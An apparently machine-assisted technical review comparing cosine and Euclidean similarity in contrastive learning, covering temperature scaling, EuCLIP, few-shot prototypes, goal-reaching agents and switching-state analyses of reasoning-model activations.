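Suppose a path starts at s and ends at e, and someone wants to estimate a point w in between. If each step depends only on the one before, the density of w is proportional to p(w|s) p(e|w). Eysenbach and colleagues solved this for InfoNCE with negative squared distance. In their simplest case, both factors are normal with variance one, so

p(w | s, e) ∝ exp( −½‖w − s‖² − ½‖e − w‖² )

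This peaks at the midpoint, (s + e)/2, and several intermediate points fall at equal intervals along the straight line.

They limit the average squared length of the embeddings instead of fixing every length at one. They assume the embeddings form a round Gaussian cloud, because that is the most spread-out distribution with a given average squared length. A tight limit pulls the estimates towards the origin. For example, with an average squared length of one per output, the estimate is 0.4(s + e) rather than 0.5(s + e).

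The path can also curve. If the extra linear map A that they apply to the anchor is a rotation and the length limit is loose, the i-th of n intermediate points is

(1 − i/(n+1)) Aⁱ s + (i/(n+1)) A^−(n+1−i) e

This is still linear in the two endpoints, but it turns the start forward i times and the end back the remaining n + 1 − i times. The paper's formula turns each endpoint only once, which is correct for a single intermediate point.

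The same calculation works on the sphere if the embeddings are uniform and the steps follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution:

p(w | s, e) ∝ exp( κ w·(s + e) )

Under cosine similarity, the distribution over intermediate points peaks at the midpoint of the arc between the endpoints s and e, with sharpness κ‖s + e‖. When the endpoints are 60 degrees apart, ‖s + e‖ is 1.73. At 169 degrees it is about 0.2, and for opposite endpoints it is zero, so every intermediate point is equally likely. Under squared distance, the estimate is equally precise however far apart the endpoints are.

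Straight-line interpolation between unit vectors also turns the vector at an uneven rate. If the endpoints are 120 degrees apart, moving a quarter of the way along the line and rescaling to unit length turns the vector by about 19 degrees instead of 30.

Eysenbach and colleagues gave a simple controller a series of interpolated points to follow through a maze, which raised its success rate on the most difficult goals from 18% to 84%. Interpolating with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, worked less well. They didn't test a cosine encoder, so the result favours their learned map over PCA but isn't evidence against placing embeddings on a sphere.

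### Switching states in reasoning models

Harrasse and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with versions fine-tuned on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5-32B with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The models solved mathematics problems from GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH-500, and answered MMLU-Pro questions on many subjects. The team embedded the activations with a cosine-trained encoder, then fitted their switching model, which has one linear rule for each regime, or state, and a transition matrix that gives the probability of moving from one state to another. The team chose the number of states with a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

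The table gives averages over the four datasets, with the base model first and the reasoning model second. "Staying" is the share of steps on which the state doesn't change. "Transition structure" is the average total variation distance between a row of the transition matrix and completely even switching. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Model | States in use | Staying | Transition structure | Staying minus 1/states |
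|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5/QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

Harrasse and colleagues call the rise in transition structure their most consistent result. But if staying in the same state is the only transition more likely than 1/K, where K is the number of states, the measure of this structure equals the staying probability minus 1/K. That formula reproduces all eight averages to within 0.02. The rise therefore adds little to the other two findings, that reasoning models use more states or stay in them longer. For Qwen-14B, the staying probability hardly changes, so nearly all of the rise comes from the larger number of states.

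Both quantities could depend on the sphere. A curved or unevenly timed path can need more linear rules, and a stretch that looks slow on the sphere can count as one long-lasting state. Harrasse and colleagues report no Euclidean version of the encoder for comparison, so this is an inference from the geometry.

They also don't state whether they fitted the switching model to vectors scaled to length one or to unscaled vectors. Their loss uses scaled vectors, but their equations for the dynamics use the symbol for unscaled ones. If they fitted it to scaled vectors, Gaussian noise around a linear rule would predict points off the sphere, so their theorem that the states are recoverable couldn't apply exactly. If they fitted it to unscaled vectors, the vectors' lengths, which the loss doesn't constrain, would affect the rules, the distances between states and the prediction scores.

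### What the controls rule out

Training on neighbouring sentences could itself make a path look persistent. For example, Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared ways of dividing a solution from GPT-OSS-20B into runs of tokens. A sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation by a few active features, gave longer runs when its training included a contrastive loss over time. On the one sample they show, these runs averaged 4.6 tokens, compared with 2.2 to 2.6 for baselines without a temporal loss. But the boundaries of the longer runs didn't match the phases of the reasoning.

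Harrasse and colleagues tested whether using adjacent sentences as positives explains the difference in staying probability between base and reasoning models. They retrained their encoder with random, non-adjacent sentences from the same solution as positives. With five states, the reasoning model still had the higher staying probability in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The average fell from 0.66 to 0.58 for base models and from 0.81 to 0.79 for reasoning models. Adjacent positives therefore don't explain the difference. However, the new positives still draw sentences from one solution together, so a state could persist because the topic does. The new encoder also still placed its embeddings on a sphere, so the test doesn't show how that choice affects the trajectories.

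Another control shuffled the sentences of each solution after embedding them. On GSM8K, the average run in one state fell from 7.98 to 3.04 sentences for the Qwen-14B reasoning model and from 3.20 to 1.96 for its base model. The switching model predicted the next point better than a single linear rule before the shuffle but worse after it. This shows that order matters, but order would also matter for a smooth path without discrete states.

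In the same test, with the sentences in their true order, switching between rules explained an additional 0.035 to 0.116 of the variance compared with a single rule. In all six comparisons reported for GSM8K and MATH-500, this improvement was smaller for the reasoning model than for its base model. This is some evidence against reading the main result to mean that switching helps prediction more when the fitted model has more states.

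Differences in accuracy don't explain the longer runs either. On GSM8K problems that both versions solved, the average run grew from 2.18 to 4.73 sentences for Qwen-1.5B and from 2.86 to 8.65 for Qwen-14B.

### PCA and the case for continuous movement

PCA, by comparison, does not place points on a sphere. It is a linear projection, so a straight path at constant speed stays straight and keeps a constant speed, unless it runs entirely in the discarded directions and shrinks to a point. PCA can therefore hide movement, but it can't turn steady movement into movement with pauses, as scaling to length one can.

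*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* used PCA to reduce sentence-level activations to 40 dimensions, which kept about half the variance. A model that switches among four states explained 68% of the variance in the next activation, compared with 51% for a single linear rule. Switching can therefore improve predictions without a contrastive loss or a sphere. The study removed small moves between sentences before fitting, so it is little use for judging how long pauses last.

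When Harrasse and colleagues replaced their encoder with PCA, the broad difference between base and reasoning models remained. Predictions were competitive in some settings, but the switching model divided the paths into many short-lived states. The difference between models therefore appears without the spherical embedding, while the long plateaus depend on how the activations are mapped. The comparison can't show whether the sphere causes the plateaus, because switching to PCA also removes the nonlinear encoder and the training on time.

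They also derive a condition under which their encoder should predict better than PCA. It held in 16 of 24 cases for reasoning models and 4 of 16 for base models. The condition compares upper limits on two errors, so it doesn't show which error is actually lower. It also depends on the units, since multiplying all the PCA coordinates by 10 shifts the threshold by 4.6 without changing the paths' shape.

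*Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete* presents the strongest challenge to discrete states. Gupta and Kumar fitted switching linear models to activations from the DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama-8B. Across 997 solutions to MATH problems, the states shared almost no information with the reasoning phase, scoring at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 (no shared information) to 1 (a perfect match). The states instead varied with position in the text and type of token.

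Gupta and Kumar conclude that reasoning is a continuous process, but their results are also consistent with distinct phases. The directions that PCA ranked highest were unrelated to those that distinguished the phases, so a contrastive encoder might recover phases that PCA discards. However, the encoder might also divide continuous movement into plateaus. Training it with Euclidean similarity would help distinguish these possibilities, since plateaus that appeared only with cosine similarity would be suspect.

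Evidence from unembedded activations doesn't settle whether reasoning steps form separate states or a smooth path. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found that linear classifiers could identify individual reasoning steps, with nearly perfect accuracy for steps 3 to 5 in deep layers, even in base models. If the steps lay along a straight line, no single linear boundary could separate step 3 from both step 2 and step 4. A smoothly curving path would allow this separation, so the result suggests that the path bends but doesn't require separate states.

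*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with checkable answers rearranges the local geometry of a model's representations but preserves the global geometry. This qualifies the claim that reasoning training reorganises a model globally, though both could be right if training changes the path activations take through a largely unchanged space. Three of the four reasoning models that Harrasse and colleagues studied also learned from another model's written solutions rather than by reinforcement learning, so the two studies mostly cover different kinds of training.

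### Learning the movement together with the map

González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024) give another reason to be careful about rules fitted after contrastive training. In *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, they prove that a shared encoder can't recover hidden dynamics if the loss contains no model of the movement. The same problem appeared in the earlier example of a variable that returns to its average, where a copy of the anchor always scored highest. Harrasse and colleagues train their encoder without a model of the movement in the loss and add the switching rules afterwards.

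The proposed remedy uses a movement model to predict the anchor's next position, then compares the prediction with the candidates by negative squared distance. González Laiz and colleagues proved that, with Gaussian noise and unlimited data, this recovers the hidden variables up to a linear transformation and a shift, along with the rule that moves them. In simulations with switching rotations in six dimensions, a linear regression on the embedding explained 76.8% of the variance in the hidden variables without a movement model, and 99.5% with one that switched between linear rules.

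The mismatch matters less when random changes are large compared with the regular movement. In a slow, noisy version of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, even the encoder without a movement model scored 99.7%. Each simulation used a million time points, far more than most collections of reasoning traces contain. Still, the method is a direct Euclidean alternative for reasoning models, and it would estimate the map and the switching rules together.

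### Interventions and behaviour

Some of Harrasse and colleagues' evidence doesn't depend on how the map looks. They had another language model label sentences by reasoning stage, and one state of the Qwen-1.5B reasoning model contained 78% of the sentences about uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. The states therefore reflect differences in the text, though a Euclidean map might group the same sentences together.

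The "state-swap" test is weaker evidence than its name suggests. It shuffles which fitted rule applies to which state, and predictions get worse. This shows that the rules differ, but the language model runs unchanged, so the test is evidence only about the fitted rules.

A second intervention does change the model. Every 20 tokens, it locates the base model's activation on the reasoning model's map, finds the most likely next state, and pushes the activation in the corresponding direction. Because the probabilities of staying in the same state are near 0.8, the most likely next state is usually the current one, so the push mostly reinforces the rule already in use.

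They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, at least one of eight new attempts succeeded on 60% of these GSM8K problems for Qwen-1.5B and 46% for Llama-8B. Comparing these results with zero is misleading because the team chose problems the model had already failed. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight new attempts without steering. Fresh unsteered attempts and pushes of the same size in random directions would show how much the map contributed.

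The team also used the states to abandon unpromising solutions early. Compared with self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several attempts, this raised accuracy in 11 of 12 settings, by 4.5 percentage points on average across all 12. This is better evidence that the map contains useful information about success, because selection didn't force the baseline to zero. Repeating the test with a Euclidean encoder would show whether that information depends on the sphere.

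Researchers can also measure a trajectory without a low-dimensional map. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) followed activations through a model's layers and used PCA only for plots. At each layer, they took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to lie. They then computed the cosine similarity between the two differences in the full activation space. The differences started out nearly parallel and ended up nearly opposite.

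Subtracting two averages cancels any common shift, so this use of cosine doesn't depend on the origin. It can still mislead if the averages are so close that a small change reverses the difference. Yang and colleagues therefore also checked how well a linear classifier could separate true from false statements. It separated them well when the model was lying on instruction but less well when the model was hallucinating, and they consider the angle less meaningful in the second case.

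## Why do high-dimensional comparisons disagree on which choice works better?

Encoders with two or three outputs usually did better when their embeddings were not confined to the sphere. With hundreds or thousands of outputs, published comparisons contradict each other. In *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives*, Lee (2025) trained SimCLR with three similarity functions and tested each version with a linear classifier on ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 65.98% with cosine similarity, 10.63% with negative Euclidean distance between unscaled vectors, and 0.43% with the unnormalised dot product. But when Chou and Alam trained encoders on images and captions, EuCLIP, which uses Euclidean distance, classified 35.17% of ImageNet photographs correctly, slightly more than the 34.73% for CLIP, which uses cosine similarity.

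| | Lee | Chou and Alam |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1.28 million ImageNet photographs | 12.3 million image–caption pairs from DataComp |
| Image network | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| Training | 100 epochs in batches of 512 | 128 million samples in batches of 4,096 |
| Accuracy measure | Linear classifier on an earlier layer | Nearest class caption in the embedding |
| Temperature | 0.5 for every similarity | Learned, with a separate starting value for squared distance |
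| Other changes for the Euclidean version | None | Final normalisation layer removed, extra loss added |

Chou and Alam tried several Euclidean versions on ViT-B/32, a network that takes less compute, then picked the one with the best ImageNet score and trained it at full size. They left CLIP at its standard settings. Lee changed only the similarity function. Cosines and distances have different scales, so the same temperature affects them differently, and Lee's comparison may not be the stricter test.

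### An earlier dispute about scale

A similar disagreement arose in few-shot classification. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) averaged the embeddings of each class's few examples into a single point, the prototype. They classified a new image with a softmax over its negative squared distances to the prototypes, which is the InfoNCE formula with prototypes as candidates. Squared distance was much more accurate than cosine on miniImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They suspected this was because the mean of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them, so averaging suits squared distance but not cosine.

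Oreshkin, Rodriguez and Lacoste (2018), in *TADAM*, found a simpler explanation. They repeated the experiment and also multiplied the cosine by a constant, which is the same as changing the temperature. They chose the constant on validation data. The table gives accuracy with five examples per class. FC100 is a few-shot version of CIFAR-100.

| Similarity | miniImageNet, 5 classes per training task | miniImageNet, 20 classes | FC100, 5 classes | FC100, 20 classes |
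|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 67.7% | 68.9% | 51.1% | 50.3% |
| Cosine, unscaled | 54.5% | 53.9% | 40.9% | 37.1% |
| Cosine, scaled | 68.2% | 68.1% | 51.0% | 49.6% |

Scaling closed almost the whole gap, which leaves little for the geometric argument to explain. Without scaling, the cosine's narrow range keeps the softmax from becoming confident. If 20 classes are as far apart as possible, their cosines are −1/19, and an image exactly on its own prototype still gives that class only

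e / (e + 19e^(−1/19)) ≈ 13%

of the weight. This is the loss floor again, and a Euclidean encoder avoids it by lengthening its vectors.

Oreshkin and colleagues also worked out that at a very high temperature, all the wrong prototypes repel an image with equal weight. At a very low temperature, only the nearest prototype does, and images that are already classified correctly contribute nothing. Accuracy was highest at temperatures between these extremes.

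### A temperature thousands of times too low

In Lee's experiment, the temperature may have been far too low for Euclidean distances. The network ends with batch normalisation, which gives each of the 2,048 outputs a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the batch, before any learned rescaling. The squared length of an embedding therefore averages 2,048 at the start of training, and the squared distance between two unrelated embeddings averages 4,096.

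Suppose every vector has length √2048, or about 45. Positive pairs have reached a cosine of 0.5, and the 1,022 negatives are still at right angles to the anchor. At a temperature of 0.5, the similarities then give these shares:

| Similarity | Positive | Negative | Difference divided by 0.5 | Positive's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Negative distance | −45 | −64 | 37 | over 99.99% |
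| Negative squared distance | −2,048 | −4,096 | 4,096 | over 99.99% |
| Dot product | 1,024 | 0 | 2,048 | over 99.99% |

The encoder still has a lot to learn from these pairs under cosine, but under the other three functions the loss is practically zero and learning from them stops. For vectors of this length, matching cosine at a temperature of 0.5 would require a temperature of 2,048 for squared distance, 1,024 for the dot product, and about 19 for unsquared distance.

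A footnote in Lee gives the squared formula under the name "negative Euclidean distance", so it is unclear whether the experiment used the distance or its square. Both versions have the problem. Lee also mentions a risk of numerical overflow when embeddings aren't scaled to length one, as one would expect if the similarities were very large compared with the temperature.

A modest error in the temperature wouldn't explain the result. In Lee's CIFAR-10 tests with cosine similarity, accuracy stayed between 82.4% and 85.0% as the temperature fell from 1 to 0.125. But the mismatch here is a factor of about 37 for unsquared distance and 4,100 for squared distance. This explanation is inferred from the published settings, and repeating the experiment at several temperatures would test it. Letting the embeddings leave the sphere is unlikely to cause a 55-point drop by itself, since Böhm and colleagues'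 Euclidean encoder with 128 outputs came within a point of their cosine encoder on CIFAR-10.

### EuCLIP's design choices

Chou and Alam's tests with ViT-B/32 help separate the effects of their design choices. "Final layer" means layer normalisation at the end of both encoders, and "extra loss" means a loss term that treats captions as more general than images.

| Similarity | Final layer | Extra loss | ImageNet | Average of 38 datasets |
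|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine (CLIP) | yes | no | 27.92% | 31.1% |
| Arc length on the sphere | yes | no | 27.80% | 32.0% |
| Squared distance | no | no | 27.66% | 31.1% |
| Distance | no | no | 26.03% | 29.8% |
| Distance | yes | no | 25.09% | 30.9% |
| Squared distance (EuCLIP) | no | yes | 28.97% | 31.8% |
| Squared distance | yes | yes | 22.22% | 27.2% |

Without the extra loss, squared distance and cosine are practically tied, so EuCLIP's lead at full size is poor evidence for Euclidean similarity. Chou and Alam report no full-size Euclidean model without the extra loss, and no cosine model with it. The lead is also only 0.44 points, and with 50,000 test images, sampling error alone is about 0.2 points for each model.

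Arc length replaces the cosine with the negative angle between two vectors. It ranks candidates in the same order but weights them differently. Using it made little difference on ImageNet. Over much of the range, the two formulas differ by a nearly constant amount. Between 60 and 90 degrees, for example, the cosine falls by 0.50 and the negative angle falls by 0.52 radians.

Unsquared distance did 1.6 points worse than squared distance on ImageNet. Chou and Alam suggest that squaring helps regulate the norms, and note that the gradient of the square root grows without bound near zero. But the starting temperatures also differed. Models with unsquared distance started at CLIP's usual 0.07. That value made training with squared distance unstable, so most of those models started at 1 instead, and some with the extra loss needed about 2.7. Chou and Alam also divided distances by the square root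 of the number of outputs, so that the typical distance wouldn't depend on that number. Lee's comparison used neither adjustment.

Removing the final layer normalisation mattered most for EuCLIP. This layer gives every vector the same length before the last linear map, so the outputs lie on an ellipsoid and their lengths can't vary freely. Restoring the layer lowered ImageNet accuracy from 28.97% to 22.22%, and from 35.17% to 29.48% at full size.

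Chou and Alam attribute the drop to the lost freedom, but that may not fully explain it. A linear map to fewer dimensions can fill the inside of an ellipsoid, just as the surface of a ball casts a solid shadow, and a ViT-B image encoder reduces 768 dimensions to 512. With unsquared distance and no extra loss, keeping the layer lowered the ImageNet score by 0.9 points but raised the 38-dataset average by 1.1. The large drop appeared only when squared distance and the extra loss were used together.

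With a tenth as many training samples, cosine scored highest on ImageNet, at 4.96%, compared with 4.18% for squared distance without the extra loss and 3.48% for EuCLIP. Chou and Alam suspect that the sphere discourages memorisation when data is scarce. However, these runs lasted only 3,125 steps and were sensitive to the starting temperature, so the Euclidean encoders may have had too little time to find a suitable scale.

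### EuCLIP's distances from the origin

The extra term is called an entailment loss. For a caption at x, it defines a cone with its tip at x, opening away from the origin with a half-angle of

arcsin( min(1, K/‖x‖) )

where K is 0.3 in EuCLIP. An image inside the cone adds nothing to the loss, and an image outside adds the angle by which it misses. A caption 0.6 from the origin has a half-angle of 30 degrees, and one at 0.3 or closer has 90 degrees. Moving captions inwards widens their cones, so more images fall inside them.

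In EuCLIP, captions lie closer to the origin than images do. When Chou and Alam removed the entailment loss, the two sets of distances looked identical, so the separation comes from that loss and not from squared distance. Distance from the origin has a meaning in EuCLIP because the entailment loss depends on where the origin is. But the loss always treats the caption as more general than the image, so the separation isn't evidence that the encoder learned this relationship from the data.

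The points don't form neat rings around a common centre either. With the entailment loss, the distance from the origin to the average embedding rose from 0.30 to 1.24 in the ViT-B/32 models, which Chou and Alam call unexpected.

Another test for hierarchy moved in 50 steps from an image's embedding to the origin, or to the average embedding for CLIP, and recorded the nearest caption at each step. Across 60 images, the paths passed an average of 2.25 distinct captions in EuCLIP and 1.82 in CLIP. Counting only captions whose cones contained the current point raised EuCLIP's average to 3.78 when the cone parameter K was 0.8. No captions qualified when K was between 0.3 and 0.7, although training had used 0.3. The evidence for a richer hierarchy therefore depends heavily on using a different K from the one used in training.

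### Reaching goals

Contrastive learning can also train agents to reach goals without rewards. The anchor is a situation and an action, and the positive is a later situation from the same run. Similarity then estimates how likely the action is to lead to a given goal.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, introduced JaxGCRL, a set of simulated tasks for such agents. They compared five similarity functions on four tasks with a four-legged robot, Ant, and one in which a robotic arm pushes an object. Cosine similarity did clearly worse overall than Euclidean distance, the dot product and L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences between coordinates).

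Their formula for cosine has no temperature, though. The largest weight it can give a candidate is e² (about 7.4) times the smallest, while a goal one step away can be thousands of times as likely as one across a maze. Unscaled cosine had the same limitation in few-shot learning, so its poor result is weak evidence against putting embeddings on a sphere.

The other functions avoid this problem because they can adjust their own scale, yet the best one still depended on the task. L1 and Euclidean distance worked well for Ant but poorly for the arm. With larger networks and 300 million steps of experience, Euclidean distance did best in three walking tasks, and the dot product did best when Ant had to push a ball. Results varied widely between runs, but differences between tasks are a more plausible explanation for the disagreement than a badly chosen temperature.

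Later results were also mixed. In *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), distance was slightly better on average than the dot product for robot manipulation. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), which trained agents to seek out unfamiliar situations, found that L1 distance worked best for simulated robots and Euclidean distance for Craftax, a survival game. It didn't test cosine, but found that normalising the embeddings before computing the agent's reward was crucial. So even when the loss uses a distance, normalised embeddings can work better for a later use.

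Squaring the distance helped in EuCLIP, but Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that it made their agents worse, especially at staying near a goal. They point out that squared distance breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour.

Squared and unsquared Euclidean distance can favour different shapes for the same data. Suppose an agent wanders at random along a long corridor, with the same chance of stopping at every step. The anchor is its starting position and the positive is where it stops. The probability of stopping at a given position then falls by a constant factor with each step away from the anchor. If negatives are spread evenly, unsquared distance fits these probabilities exactly with evenly spaced points on a straight line. With squared distance, a single encoder could fit them exactly only if every step were at right angles to all the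 others, so ten steps would need ten dimensions.

Squaring the distance can matter on a sphere too. *Hyperbolic vs Euclidean Embeddings in Few-Shot Learning* (2023) used unsquared distance between embeddings of fixed length. In most of its experiments, this beat the best methods based on hyperbolic space, a curved space in which volume grows exponentially with distance. Earlier comparisons had used squared distance for the Euclidean baseline.

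Even with the same method, which function works better can depend on the data. *Training neural audio classifiers with few data* (2018) tested prototypical networks on two sound collections. With enough training examples, cosine was about 5% more accurate on one collection, while Euclidean distance was better by a large margin on the other. Feng and Watanabe similarly found that the better choice depended on the task when they compared cosine with the dot product.

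### What a fair swap requires

A fair comparison uses the same data, pairs, batches, encoder, number of outputs, training time and additional losses for both similarities. To test whether restricting embeddings to a sphere matters, it should also keep the kernel the same by comparing cosine similarity with squared Euclidean distance.

Squared Euclidean distance needs a different temperature from cosine. If cosine training uses temperature τ and the unscaled vectors start with typical length r, the matching temperature for squared distance is about 2r²τ. This is only a starting point because the lengths change during training, so each version then needs its own search. *Diagnosing and Remedying Shot Sensitivity with Cosine Few-Shot Learners* (2022) similarly divides squared distance, but not cosine, by the network's width, and learns a temperature for both.

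The learning rate and weight decay also need separate tuning for each similarity, because vector length affects training differently under each. Losses that score each pair separately, such as the one used in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, need a learned offset when the similarity is a negative distance. These losses turn a similarity into a probability that is 50% at zero, and a negative distance can't exceed zero, so without the offset even a perfect positive pair would get only 50%. InfoNCE doesn't need an offset because a constant added to every similarity cancels out.

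Normalisation layers near the output also need checking, because they can restrict embedding lengths even when the similarity function doesn't. The evaluation should use the similarity each encoder was trained with, in line with Bouhsine's warning against applying cosine to raw embeddings from dot-product training. A linear classifier on a shared earlier layer can serve as a second measure. Differences as small as EuCLIP's require repeated runs.

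None of these comparisons meets all the conditions. For cosine and squared distance, Chou and Alam's comparison of ViT-B/32 models trained without the entailment loss comes closest, and the models' accuracies are nearly the same.

Models with equal accuracy can produce embeddings with different shapes. Those two models both average 31.1% across 38 datasets, although one compares only directions and the other also uses lengths. Adding the entailment loss raised the Euclidean model's average by only 0.7 points but separated captions from images by their distance from the origin. A nearest-caption test can miss such differences because its result depends only on which caption is closest. For example, moving two distant groups of classes further apart can leave every answer unchanged. Claims about gaps, rings or distances from a centre therefore require comparing the two embeddings directly.
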